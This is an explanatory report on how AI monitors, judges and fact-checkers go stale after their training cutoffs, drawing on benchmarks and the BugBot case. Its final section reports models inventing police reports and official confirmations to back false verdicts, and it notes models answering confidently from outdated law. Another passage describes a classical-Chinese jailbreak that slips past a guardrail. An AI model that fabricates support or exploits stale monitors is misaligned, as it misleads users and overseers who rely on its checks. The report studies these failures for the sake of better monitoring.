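# Stale Knowledge in AI Monitors and Judges

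## What does it mean for an AI monitor or judge to go out of date?

An AI checker is a model that reviews the text or actions of people or other AI systems. Companies use checkers to screen requests for harm, grade chatbot answers, verify claims and look for mistakes in code. When the checker is a language model, its knowledge of the world comes from training text that ends at some date. After that date, people launch products, amend laws and invent ways around the filters. A checker goes out of date when such changes accumulate while the model stays the same. It can then raise a false alarm, by flagging something correct or harmless, or make a miss, by passing something wrong or harmful.

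A case from June 2025 illustrates most of what it means for an AI monitor to go out of date. The code editor Cursor had introduced BugBot, an automatic reviewer. According to Cursor's *Bugbot, Background Agent access to everyone, and one-click MCP install*, BugBot reads pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) and comments when it finds an issue. One user's pull request replaced the name of an older Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with that of a newer one, claude-sonnet-4-20250514. BugBot reported this as a bug. In a comment that the user copied into a forum post titled *FALSE BUG*, it said the new name was invalid because "Claude 4" did not exist, and warned that calls to the model would fail.

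The name was valid. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) announced Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May, and the user's copy of Cursor was built on 21 June, so the model had been public for about a month. The user guessed that BugBot ran on an older model and that its prompt left out the current date. That is only a guess, but it fits the comment well. BugBot had appealed to Anthropic's naming conventions, a reason that would have sounded sensible a few months earlier.

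### Monitors, judges and fact-checkers

A monitor checks a system's inputs, outputs or actions for harm or misbehaviour while the system is in use. Many monitors are safety classifiers, also called guardrails. These are often small models that take a user's request, a model's reply or a whole conversation and return a label. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail at the Shenzhen company Sangfor that labels each conversation "black" or "white" and adds a broad harm category and a justification.

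A safety classifier can go out of date when the policy it enforces changes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers train a traditional classifier on thousands of safe and unsafe examples curated under a written policy. The classifier never sees the policy and has to infer the boundary between safe and unsafe content from the examples, so developers must retrain it when they change the policy. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy as an input along with the content, so developers can edit the rules without retraining. However, the models' knowledge of people, products and events still comes from training and can still go out of date.

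An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another system's answer. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test of judges on programming tasks, writes the arrangement as

J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q)

where p is the task, r the response or responses, q the instruction to act as judge, and J the verdict. The sign ⊕ stands for joining the pieces into a single prompt. Given one response, the judge returns a score; given two, it picks the better. Nothing in the formula guarantees that the prompt contains the facts on which the grade turns. Where they are missing, the judge depends on its built-in knowledge, meaning what a model can recall without anyone showing it a document. A developer can add an answer key, a reference answer to grade against, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends one particularly for factual tasks on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. For a judge,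 a false alarm means marking a correct answer wrong, and a miss means giving credit to a wrong one. A judge that compares two answers and prefers the outdated one to the current one makes both errors in a single verdict.

A fact-checker receives a claim about the world, sometimes with supporting documents, and returns a verdict such as "true" or "false". Without documents, it has only its built-in knowledge, and *RealFactBench* (2025), a benchmark of real-world claims, found that models performed significantly worse on claims from after their cutoffs. BugBot does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because it watches changes as they come in, as a monitor does, but its comment about Claude 4 was a judgement of fact. A fact-checker would have made the same mistake for the same reason.

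### Why the knowledge stops, and why nobody updates it

The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Developers usually state it as a single month, which makes it look more precise than it is. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* lists July 2025 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data, but January 2025 as the date through which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Presumably, training data covers the last months before a cutoff less fully because people keep writing about events long after they happen.

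A model's knowledge can also extend past its official cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing of any events from November 2023 onward. When the researchers told it in the prompt that its cutoff was in November 2023, it produced details of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that was not announced until 8 November. A model's own account of its cutoff is no more reliable than the official date. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated cutoffs by quizzing models on news events from 2021 to 2025. Itoplaced the cutoff of xAI's Grok 4 in late 2024, consistent with the company's stated date of November 2024, but the model itself gave November 2023. Operators therefore have to test a checker to find out how old its knowledge is.

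Training stores what a model learns in its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and developers normally don't change the weights after release. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to update the weights behind an existing model name and to release each new version under a new name. Customers want this because a program that worked yesterday should work today. Fixed weights matter even more for a checker, because scores from March and September are comparable only if the same model gave them. Further training also has technical drawbacks. Pęzik and colleagues point out that it can be impractical for large models and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new data damages knowledge or abilities that the model already had.

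So the gap between the cutoff and the present keeps growing until the operator switches to another model, which can take a long time. Claude Haiku 4.5 learned from data up to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and Anthropic still listed it as active in late November 2026, sixteen months later. Anthropic's *Models overview* suggests the latest model in Haiku, its line of small, cheap models, for high-volume work such as classification, which is much of what checkers do.

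### Five things that can change

A monitor or judge can go out of date when a fact it learned is replaced, as has since happened with the model name in the BugBot case. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company retired claude-sonnet-4-20250514 on 15 June 2026, and requests to a retired model fail. A code reviewer with training data up to the end of 2025 would recognise the name and approve the broken program, which is a miss. It might also raise a false alarm by objecting to the recommended replacement, claude-sonnet-5-5. Which error is more common depends on who wrote the material. People who follow the news will state the new fact and the checker will object, whereas a language model of about the same age as the checker will tend to repeat the old fact and the checker will agree. On balance, misses seem the more characteristic result, and they are harder to notice because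 few people complain about an approval.

A monitor or judge can go out of date when a new person or product appears after its training data was collected. Such changes mainly cause false alarms, and BugBot was in this situation in June 2025. New names and invented names look the same to the model because neither appears in its training data. A checker meant to catch invented names, as a code reviewer partly is, will tend to treat both as invented.

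A monitor or judge can go out of date when a new form of attack appears, and the result is almost always a missed attack. Ming and colleagues describe a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to produce what it should refuse) that rewrites a familiar harmful request in classical Chinese, so that it no longer resembles any attack in the guardrail's training data. Sangfor encountered 15 new threat scenarios of various kinds in about two months.

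An AI monitor or judge can go out of date when a rule or policy is amended. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for intervention. The European Union had made that value its biological limit in February 2024, after the model's likely cutoff of October 2023. The model answered from older, less protective American thresholds and expressed no doubt. Llama was giving advice in this test, not checking it, but a fact-checker with the same outdated knowledge would approve the same advice from another system. An outdated checker misses violations when a rule has become stricter, as here, and raises false alarms when a rule has been loosened, because it still enforces the old prohibition.

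A monitor or judge can go out of date when the system it checks is updated. Some safety classifiers read embeddings, the lists of numbers another model uses to represent text, and a new version of that model can shift those numbers. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) cites evidence that small shifts in representation can collapse such a classifier's accuracy while its confidence stays high. A checked system's behaviour can also change without a new version. Anthropic warns that changes to the request routing, safety classifiers and sampling around a model sometimes produce minor differences even though the weights are the same. An outdated monitor can raise false alarms or miss misbehaviour. Misses are probably the greater danger, since all the monitor's examples of misbehaviour come from the older system.

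### Input drift and concept drift

Statisticians sort these changes with two probabilities. Let x be a case that the checker receives and y the correct verdict on it. P(x) describes how often each sort of case turns up, and P(y|x) describes which verdict is correct once the case is given. Together they make up everything the checker faces, since P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x). Writing t for the time of training and t+1 for some later time:

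- Input drift: P(x) at t+1 differs from P(x) at t, while P(y|x) stays the same. The mix of cases has changed and the right answers have not.
- Concept drift: P(y|x) at t+1 differs from P(y|x) at t. The right answer to the same case has changed.

The literature uses terms for drift inconsistently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a review of more than 130 publications, uses "concept drift" for any change in P(x, y), whether it comes from P(x) or P(y|x), and notes that the two often change together. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) gives "virtual drift" and "data drift" as other names for input drift, a change in P(x), and "real drift" as a name for a change in P(y|x). Input drift is also called "covariate shift".

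*DriftGuard* (2026), which describes a system for moderating toxic comments, gives an example of input drift. It compares earlier and later comments in a public collection called Civil Comments. The share of comments that attacked someone's identity rose by 3.25 percentage points, though the correct label for a given comment did not change. The estimated risk of missing toxic comments rose slightly along with that share. An overall measure of how far the inputs had moved stayed low, at 0.0775, and did not trigger an alarm.

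Concept drift is hard to observe in isolation because the cases usually change as well. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the cases the same. It collected 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women from the Chinese social network RedNote, and expert moderators labelled each one as safe or as low, medium or high risk. A policy revision built around exemptions then changed the labels of 10,000 of the posts, though their text and images stayed the same. A model fine-tuned for the task had an average precision (the share of a label's uses that are correct) of 77.2% across the four labels under the original policy and 65.1% under the revised one.

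The model put a risk label on 15% of the safe posts under the original policy and on 32.5% under the revised policy. Exemptions ought to produce such false alarms. But among the posts that the model passed as safe, the share that broke the rules also rose, from 21.9% to 33.3%. If the model's verdicts had stayed the same, loosening the policy could not have raised that share, so the revision seems to have prohibited some posts that were previously allowed, as well as allowing some that were previously prohibited.

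The five changes map only roughly onto the two kinds of drift. New attacks, new products and updates to the checked system mostly bring unfamiliar cases, which is input drift. Replaced facts and amended rules are concept drift. BugBot's error fits either description, because code containing the name claude-sonnet-4-20250514 was a new input, while the familiar claim "Claude 4 does not exist" became false in May 2025. The classification depends partly on what the input x includes. If every case came with its date, "Claude 4 does not exist, as of April 2025" would stay true, and the concept drift would become a stream of inputs with later dates. The forum user's remark about the missing date was therefore a good one. A date in the prompt might have made BugBot's answer less confident, though it could not have supplied the information about what Anthropic released in May.

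### How a fixed model's error rate rises

Input drift alone can double a checker's error rate. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a checker errs on 5% of the cases that rest on old knowledge and on 40% of those that rest on new knowledge. If s is the share of new cases in the traffic, the total error is

0.05 × (1 − s) + 0.40 × s = 0.05 + 0.35s

Soon after release, when new cases make up 2% of traffic, the total error rate is 0.049 + 0.008 = 0.057, or 5.7%. When new cases reach 20% of traffic, it rises to 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, or 12%, even though the model and its error rate on each group have not changed. In a thousand cases, errors rise from 57 to 120, and the number that come from new cases rises from 8 to 80. An operator who keeps testing the checker on examples from before release will still measure an error rate of about 5%.

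The sum leaves out concept drift, which would also raise the 5%, because the right answers to some old cases would change. It also assumes a single error rate for all new cases, but real traffic is more varied. Still, something close to it happens in practice. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a malware detection experiment that used a conventional classifier, not a language model. The researchers trained it on the first three months of a 14-month collection and tested it on each later month. Malware from families it had never seen grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's total. The classifier caught 97% to 99% of the known families and between 70% and 96% of the new ones, depending on the month.

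The researchers in that experiment could see the gap grow because they had correct labels for every file. Operators of live safety classifiers can seldom track accuracy this way. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* points out that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until correct labels arrive, and that periodic offline tests may take days or weeks to find the problem.

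## How quickly do language models fall behind after training?

Researchers can measure the effect of a model's age directly, which most operators cannot. They train a model on text up to one date, then test how much worse it does on text from later dates. A model that gets only slightly worse has good temporal generalization. How quickly a model falls behind depends heavily on its task. Over two years, a model's predictions of news prose get roughly 6% to 16% worse by the usual measure, and some classifiers hardly change, but a remembered fact can become wrong overnight.

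### Predicting later text

Much of this research goes back to a DeepMind experiment by Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*. They scored models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Before each word, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If the text has N words, and the model gave probability pᵢ to the word that actually came in position i, then

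perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Lower perplexity is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

The researchers trained two copies of the same 287-million-parameter network and tested both on articles from 2018 and 2019. The "time-stratified" model learned only from articles published up to September 2017. The control model learned from the same amount of text, which included some articles from 2018 and 2019 but none of the test articles. Since the networks and the amounts of text match, any difference in perplexity should come from the dates of the training articles.

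| Test collection | Control model | Time-stratified model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| CustomNews | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

On WMT news, the typical probability that the model gave to the right word fell only slightly, from about 4.7% to 4.5%. The gap on CustomNews was larger partly because 35% of the control model's training text there came from the test years, compared with 6% for WMT. The 16% gap therefore reflects both how recent the control model's training text was and how outdated the other model had become.

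Some months have longer articles, which raise any model's perplexity, so comparing one model's scores for January and December could mislead. Comparing the model with the control model on the same month avoids this problem. The gap between the two models widened over the two test years in all three collections. Ending the training data earlier, in steps back to September 2012, made predictions of the same test articles steadily worse. German news showed the same pattern.

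The decline varied widely between types of words. Common nouns accounted for most of it because there are so many of them, but the model's performance worsened fastest on proper nouns and numbers. It did badly on political figures whose positions had changed, such as Bolsonaro and Pompeo, and its predictions worsened faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. On 287 words that had become frequent only recently, such as "Novichok", the older model's perplexity was about 110, five times its overall figure. A fact-checker's verdicts also tend to depend on names and numbers, so a 6% rise in average perplexity probably understates how much stale knowledge harms a checker's performance.

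More encouragingly, the model could copy one of these new words from earlier in an article, even though it had never properly learned the word. Perplexity was 695 the first time a new word appeared in an article and 76 the second time, provided that the first mention was still within the text the model could see.

Models trained on tweets seem to fall behind at a similar pace. In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) took a model trained on data up to the end of 2019 and updated it every quarter with 4.2 million newer tweets, keeping each version. Their model fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, so they used a variant of perplexity that hides each word in turn. By this measure, the version from the first quarter of 2020 did 13.68% worse on tweets from the last quarter of 2021 than on tweets from its own quarter. After one year, the decline was almost 10%.

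Those percentages compare one model on two sets of tweets, and the later tweets could have been harder to predict. The published scores also let us compare two versions on the same tweets. On tweets from late 2021, the early-2020 version scored 5.140, 15% worse than the newest version's 4.463. The newest version had also learned from more tweets, which explains some of the gap, but harder tweets don't seem to explain the decline.

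Loureiro and colleagues also trained a model on all the tweets from 2020 and 2021 in a single run. On tweets from early 2020, this model scored 4.319 and the quarterly-updated model scored 4.467 (lower is better). On tweets from the last quarter of 2021, the quarterly model did slightly better, scoring 4.463 against 4.489. Quarterly updating caused no serious forgetting.

### Recalling facts that change

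Perplexity rises slowly because most words in a text depend little on when it was written. Outdated knowledge shows up much more clearly in questions about current facts. Lazaridou and colleagues wrote 438 questions about who held various government posts in 2019 and used them to test models whose training data ended in different years. Accuracy was substantially lower for models whose data ended further from 2019.

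They then gave models a news article along with each question, and compared a model whose training data ended at the end of 2008 with one whose data ended a year later. On questions about articles from 2009, both had an F1 of 0.47. (F1 combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it gave. It runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 in many papers.) The missing year of knowledge made no difference when the article contained the answer. This is a good reason to expect grounded checking, in which the checker only compares a claim with a supplied document, to age more slowly than checking from memory.

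In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tested models' memory of facts with 50,310 fill-in-the-blank statements whose answers changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the team Cristiano Ronaldo plays for. A model further trained on news from 2010 to 2018 had an F1 of 28.1 out of 100 on statements about those years and 19.8 on statements about 2019 and 2020, a drop of 30% within two years.

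Putting the year in front of each training text, as in "year: 2014", raised the two scores to 29.6 and 22.2. But none of the models could predict a fact that changed after 2018. The dates only helped the model retain facts that had stayed the same.

Dates also mattered for facts inside the training period. Without them, "Ronaldo plays for Real Madrid" and "Ronaldo plays for Juventus" conflict, and a model can't tell which is newer. When asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, the model trained without dates answered Janet Yellen. Jerome Powell had replaced her in February 2018, before the training data ended, but the data included years of text about Yellen. A checker can therefore be out of date even about events that its training data covers.

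Ideally, a model's confidence would fall as its knowledge aged. Dhingra and colleagues tested this with 86 questions about future years, some about things that move often (the city hosting the NBA All-Star Game) and some about things that don't (the location of the Space Needle). One baseline model was equally confident on all of them, no matter how far in the future they were set. Models trained on text spread evenly over many years were less confident about later years, especially on facts that change often. The test was small and its questions were hand-picked, but it suggests that a drop in confidence can warn of stale knowledge only if the model has learned during training how often things change.

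### Which tasks age, and which barely do

In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) compared how quickly GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, falls behind on eight tasks. They fine-tuned it on data from one period and tested it on data from another. For each test period, they calculated how much worse it performed than a model trained on data from that period, then fitted a line through these gaps. The slope is the average drop in performance per time step.

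The rate of decline differed across tasks by a factor of about thirty. Models lost 7.72 F1 points a year at guessing whether a tweet came from a Republican or a Democratic politician, and as many as 40 points over five years. They lost 5.46 points per step at guessing which outlet had published a news article. They lost about one point a year at deciding whether a name in a tweet referred to a person, a place or an organisation, and 0.26 at predicting the star rating of a Yelp review.

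Some of the loss on political tweets comes from a change in the balance between the parties. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed, so a model that had learned to favor the Republican label was favoring the less common one. The clues to a tweet's party probably changed too, since the people and controversies that identify each party's tweets differ from year to year. The words people use to praise a restaurant are much more stable. The political task and the name task both used tweets, so the source of the text matters less than one might expect.

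*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) supports the general pattern, reporting that models generalize better between nearby years than between distant ones. It also reports that models lose more performance when the test data is newer than the training data than when it is older, which affects deployed checkers because they always face newer data.

Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, disagree that models generally get worse after training. They used four tasks where the right answer doesn't depend on the date: finding names in tweets, restoring capital letters, judging whether a product review is positive, and assigning news articles to newspaper sections. They trained a model on data from each period and tested it on every later period. Models built on pretrained language models such as BERT and RoBERTa did not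 necessarily get worse with time, but networks that started from random word representations got much worse on the same data. Retraining on newer examples improved results on all four tasks, even where the old model hadn't declined.

The two papers disagree partly about what counts as decline. Luu and colleagues hold the test fixed and vary the age of the training data, which measures what an operator loses by not having a newer model. Agarwal and Nenkova object that this cannot show that any model got worse, because an old classifier might score 80 every year while each new one scores 85. They also warn against relying on a single test year. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, so tweets from 2018 are longer and contain more names. A test on that year alone could exaggerate the value of recent training data.

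Luu and colleagues used several test periods, which largely meets the second objection. They compared models on the same test because a model's lower score on a later test may only mean that the later test was harder. An operator needs both designs. Scoring one model on successive tests addresses whether the checker makes more mistakes than it used to, and scoring older and newer models on the same test addresses whether a newer checker would make fewer.

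The reassuring result has limits. Two of the four tasks used New York Times articles from 1987 to 2004, and BERT and RoBERTa were released more than a decade later, so their pretraining may well have included text from the test years. Agarwal and Nenkova acknowledge the overlap but conclude from two further sets of experiments that it probably doesn't explain the result. A larger limit is that the experiment deliberately excluded tasks whose correct answers depend on the date, such as fact-checking. The evidence therefore suggests only that a monitor for something like an angry tone might stay accurate for years.

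### Do stronger models age faster?

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether larger models fall behind more slowly by training one 60% larger than the original. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower, but it fell behind at the same rate. By the end of 2019, the smaller control model trained on recent data was outperforming the larger model trained on data that was two years old.

A later benchmark, FreshBench, seemed to show that stronger models become outdated faster. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected multiple-choice forecasting questions, such as which range President Biden's approval rating would fall into on a given day. They compared each model's accuracy on questions from before and after its release. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 66% of the questions from before its release and between 36% and 47% of those from the two-month periods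 afterwards. Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, scored 27% before release and between 18% and 33% afterwards.

"Decline" is a slightly misleading word for this, because a model may remember how events before its release turned out but has to forecast later ones, which is a different skill. A model that remembers many outcomes can therefore drop further than one that was already close to guessing. GPT-4 was still well ahead in the last period tested, with 43% against 24%. Zhu and colleagues also treated the release date as the cutoff, so events between the end of training and the release counted as past, although the model could not have read about them. This would make the measured drop too small.

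*LibEvoBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of software libraries, offers a cleaner comparison because three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 share the same training text. The larger models scored higher, but all three declined at almost the same rate as the library versions became newer, which fits the 2021 result. The evidence suggests that a stronger model starts with a higher score but its strength doesn't slow its decline, so its score can fall further where all the models are so out of date that they can only guess.

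*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) shows how easily the effect of harder tests can be mistaken for stale knowledge. All nine of its models did worse on puzzles posted after April 2026 than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier, with drops ranging from 6 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 24 for Grok 4.7. Both of those models have stated cutoffs of June 2026, as does Claude Sonnet 5.5, which dropped 16 points. The newer puzzles came from within these three models' training period, so stale knowledge can't explain their drops or the differences between them. Their scores may have fallen because the newer puzzles were harder.

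### A recent test on amended laws

Law allows a more precise test, because an amendment changes the right answer on a known day. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 115 questions about German statutes amended after 1 November 2024, which is later than the training cutoffs of the two models they tested. In one question, set in February 2025, a tenant emails an objection to the termination of a lease. The objection had to be in writing and signed until 1 January 2025, when email became sufficient. A model that remembers only the old rule will tell the tenant that the objection is invalid.

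Without search or documents, ChatGPT-5.1 reached a fully correct outcome on 40% of the questions. It applied the right version of the law in full on 14%, and its legal reasoning never earned a perfect score. Partly correct reasoning earned partial credit, and the average reasoning score was around 0.2 out of 1. Many of the correct outcomes must have come from luck or faulty arguments. Prior and colleagues note that many of the questions have two possible answers, so a guess on those would be right half the time. A model that correctly applies the old law can do worse than guessing, because the researchers picked amendments that change the answer.

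The prompt told the models to reply with a fixed sentence if they lacked sufficient information. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the older of the two, declined 22 times and got 24% of outcomes right. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined, so its answers gave no sign that its knowledge of the law was out of date, which is worrying for a checker.

The study has two limitations. Another language model graded the answers, and it agreed less closely with a human expert on answers given without the statutes than on answers given with them. The study also had no matching set of questions on unamended laws, so the 40% doesn't by itself measure a decline. The best comparison is ChatGPT-5.1's score on the same questions when the system supplied the version of the statute in force on the relevant date. It then got 83% of outcomes right, so most of its errors without the statutes came from missing knowledge rather than an inability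 to apply German law.

### Why the cutoff is not one date

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model's knowledge often doesn't end cleanly on its stated cutoff, which makes these experiments harder to apply. The paper distinguishes the reported cutoff, which the developer gives, from the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that best matches the model's knowledge. A single model can have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia, newspapers and tax law.

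Researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on every version and took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Models trained on a collection called the Pile had the lowest perplexity on pages from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. RedPajama, an open model, had a Wikipedia copy from March 2023 in its training data, but its perplexity was lowest on pages from 2019.

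Because RedPajama's training data is public, the researchers could find out why. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in it came from versions older than 2023. Developers collect much of their text from Common Crawl, a series of large copies of the web. Even a new copy contains many old pages, including outdated duplicates of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers' filters for duplicates often miss pages that differ only slightly, such as in spacing or citation numbers, so the model is trained on many old versions of an article and only one new one. This kind of check is impossible with closed models. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marone explains that the team tried its method on some closed models but could not verify the results.

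Training data also contains less about recent events, which adds to the effect of old duplicates. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) grouped questions by the year of the medical guideline behind them. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. *LibEvoBench* found a similar decline for software functions that change between versions. Scores fell by 4.8 points across releases from before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it, while scores on unchanged functions stayed flat. The paper attributes the decline to programmers having written less code with the newer versions by the time of training.

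A late cutoff doesn't guarantee good recall of late events. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that check whether academic citations are genuine. Qwen3-235B had a cutoff of June 2025, the latest among the non-Anthropic models, but it was still among the models with false-alarm rates close to the maximum.

Pęzik and colleagues built a benchmark of news questions to estimate when a model's knowledge ends. They looked for sudden drops in answer quality as the events became more recent. They used 1,713 questions, about seven for each week, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Many models had more than one drop. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The table compares the measured drops with the cutoff dates that developers and the models themselves give.

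| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | June 2024 | September 2021 or 2023 | June 2024 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | August 2024 | August 2024 | January 2023, March 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
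| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

By these measurements, the models were five to 23 months behind when they were released. The model furthest behind, gpt-oss-120b, belongs to the same OpenAI family as the gpt-oss-safeguard monitors.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that several drops in one model may correspond to separate phases of training. That may be true of some drops, but the one in early 2023 needs another explanation. At least eleven models from nine companies have their first drop on 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of training within a week of each other. A change in the benchmark's questions, or in the web text that the companies all collect, seems more likely. The final drops differ from model to model and are better evidence of a cutoff, although some models have learned to refuse questions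 about events after a certain date, which can make their knowledge appear to end too early.

Small models did worse throughout, which matters because many monitors are small. Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters averaged 0.36 on events from before its measured cutoff, while the 27-billion version started at 1.11. After their cutoffs, the small model declined to answer 13% of the questions and the larger one 46%, although the prompt had told both to say when they didn't know. The small model had less knowledge of recent events and was more likely to make up an answer.

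Stated cutoffs have since moved forward. *LibEvoBench* lists August 2025 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and December 2025 for GPT-5.5. *Puzzling-Bench* lists June 2026, one of the latest cutoffs, for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In early December 2026, a checker running on one of these models is about five to sixteen months behind by its developer's own date, and probably further behind in practice.

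## How well do fact-checking models judge events after their training cutoff?

A fact-checking model that relies only on built-in knowledge can either decline to judge a claim about an event after its training cutoff or guess from how plausible the claim sounds. In most tests, such models do worse on claims about later events, but the size of the drop varies widely, and some tests show no drop. Much of this variation comes from which claims the researchers chose and how they counted refusals.

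### GPT-4o's fall on RealFactBench

*RealFactBench* contains about 6,000 claims. Some are settled facts from older collections, and more than 4,000 are claims from 2020 to 2025 taken from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. The researchers asked seven models to answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and to use "unknown" only when no evidence was available. They then compared results on claims from before 2024 with results on claims from 2025.

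| Model | Macro F1, before 2024 | Macro F1, 2025 | "Unknown", before 2024 | "Unknown", 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.9% | 45.4% | 8.3% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 48.7% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.4% | 48.5% | 10.8% | 29.3% |
| Moonshot-V1 | 68.6% | 51.6% | 6.9% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.8% | 54.2% | 8.3% | 19.3% |
| Qwen-Plus | 64.8% | 51.9% | 11.1% | 20.5% |
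| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.9% | 64.4% | 5.6% | 9.0% |

All seven models scored lower on the newer claims than on the older ones, with GPT-4o falling from 70.07% to 48.74%. However, the two sets of claims differ in more than their dates. The paper describes GPT-4o's scores as accuracy in its text but as macro F1 in its table. Macro F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for true claims and false claims.

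GPT-4o answered "unknown" almost four times as often on the 2025 claims, and those answers seem to count as errors. The evidence is in another of the paper's experiments, in which the researchers gave GPT-4o web search and retested only the claims it had misclassified. Its rate of "unknown" answers across the benchmark fell from 17% to 3%, which could happen only if most of the "unknown" answers were among the misclassified ones. If the same scoring applies to the comparison by date, dividing each score by the share of claims that GPT-4o actually judged gives a rough correction:

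- Before 2024: 70.07 ÷ 0.925 ≈ 76%
- 2025: 48.74 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 69%

On the claims it judged, GPT-4o would then have lost about 7 points, not 21. This estimate treats macro F1 as accuracy, which is reasonable only if true and false claims are about equally common, so it gives just a rough idea of how much refusals could matter.

A change in the mix of true and false claims can also lower macro F1, even if the checker judges each kind as accurately as before. If a checker judges 75% of true claims and 75% of false claims correctly, its macro F1 is 75% when the two kinds are equally common. When 90% of the claims are false, its macro F1 falls to 61%, because the false claims it wrongly accepts outnumber the true ones it rightly accepts by three to one. The labels in *RealFactBench* are uneven, and GPT-4o scored below 59% on each of the three types of task but 64.5% on all of them together, which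 suggests that the mix differs between tasks.

The later claims may also be harder. The three tasks cover settled knowledge, rumours and reported events, and most of the models did worst on events. The 2025 set may contain more events and fewer settled facts. GPT-4o's results on it are almost the same as its results on reported events from all years, where it had a macro F1 of 49.0% and answered "unknown" 32% of the time. But events are hard partly because many of them are recent, so this explanation overlaps with missing knowledge. Missing knowledge probably accounts for some of the fall, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the newest models in the test, declined the least.

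### Chinese rumours and invented confirmations

*CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares models' accuracy on claims from before and after each model's own training cutoff. It uses 20,435 claims from Chinese fact-checking sites and news outlets, dated from March 2017 to October 2024, of which just over half were true. Across nineteen models, average accuracy was 77.3% on claims from before the cutoff and 70.4% on later ones. GPT-4o fell from 86.2% to 76.2%. Refusals can't explain these drops, because the models had to label each claim "rumour" or "not rumour".

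A small experiment with people gives a rough check on whether the later claims were harder. Twelve volunteers, from elementary school pupils to master's students, judged without help 70 claims from before November 2023 and 70 from afterwards. They averaged 67% on the earlier claims and 68% on the later ones. GPT-4o, working alone on the same claims, fell from 78% to 71%. People have no training cutoff, so we would expect this pattern if GPT-4o did worse on the later claims because it lacked knowledge.

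The researchers also examined 22,000 explanations that the models gave for their verdicts, and judged 4,891 of them flawed. The most common flaw was invented support, which a human reviewer could easily mistake for evidence. In August 2024, a rumour claimed that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. One model answered that this was not a rumour, citing a police report and a confirmation from the local government, but the police had found that no such case occurred. In a sample of breaking news, about 30% of replies used stock phrases of this kind, such as that CCTV and the BBC had covered the event widely.

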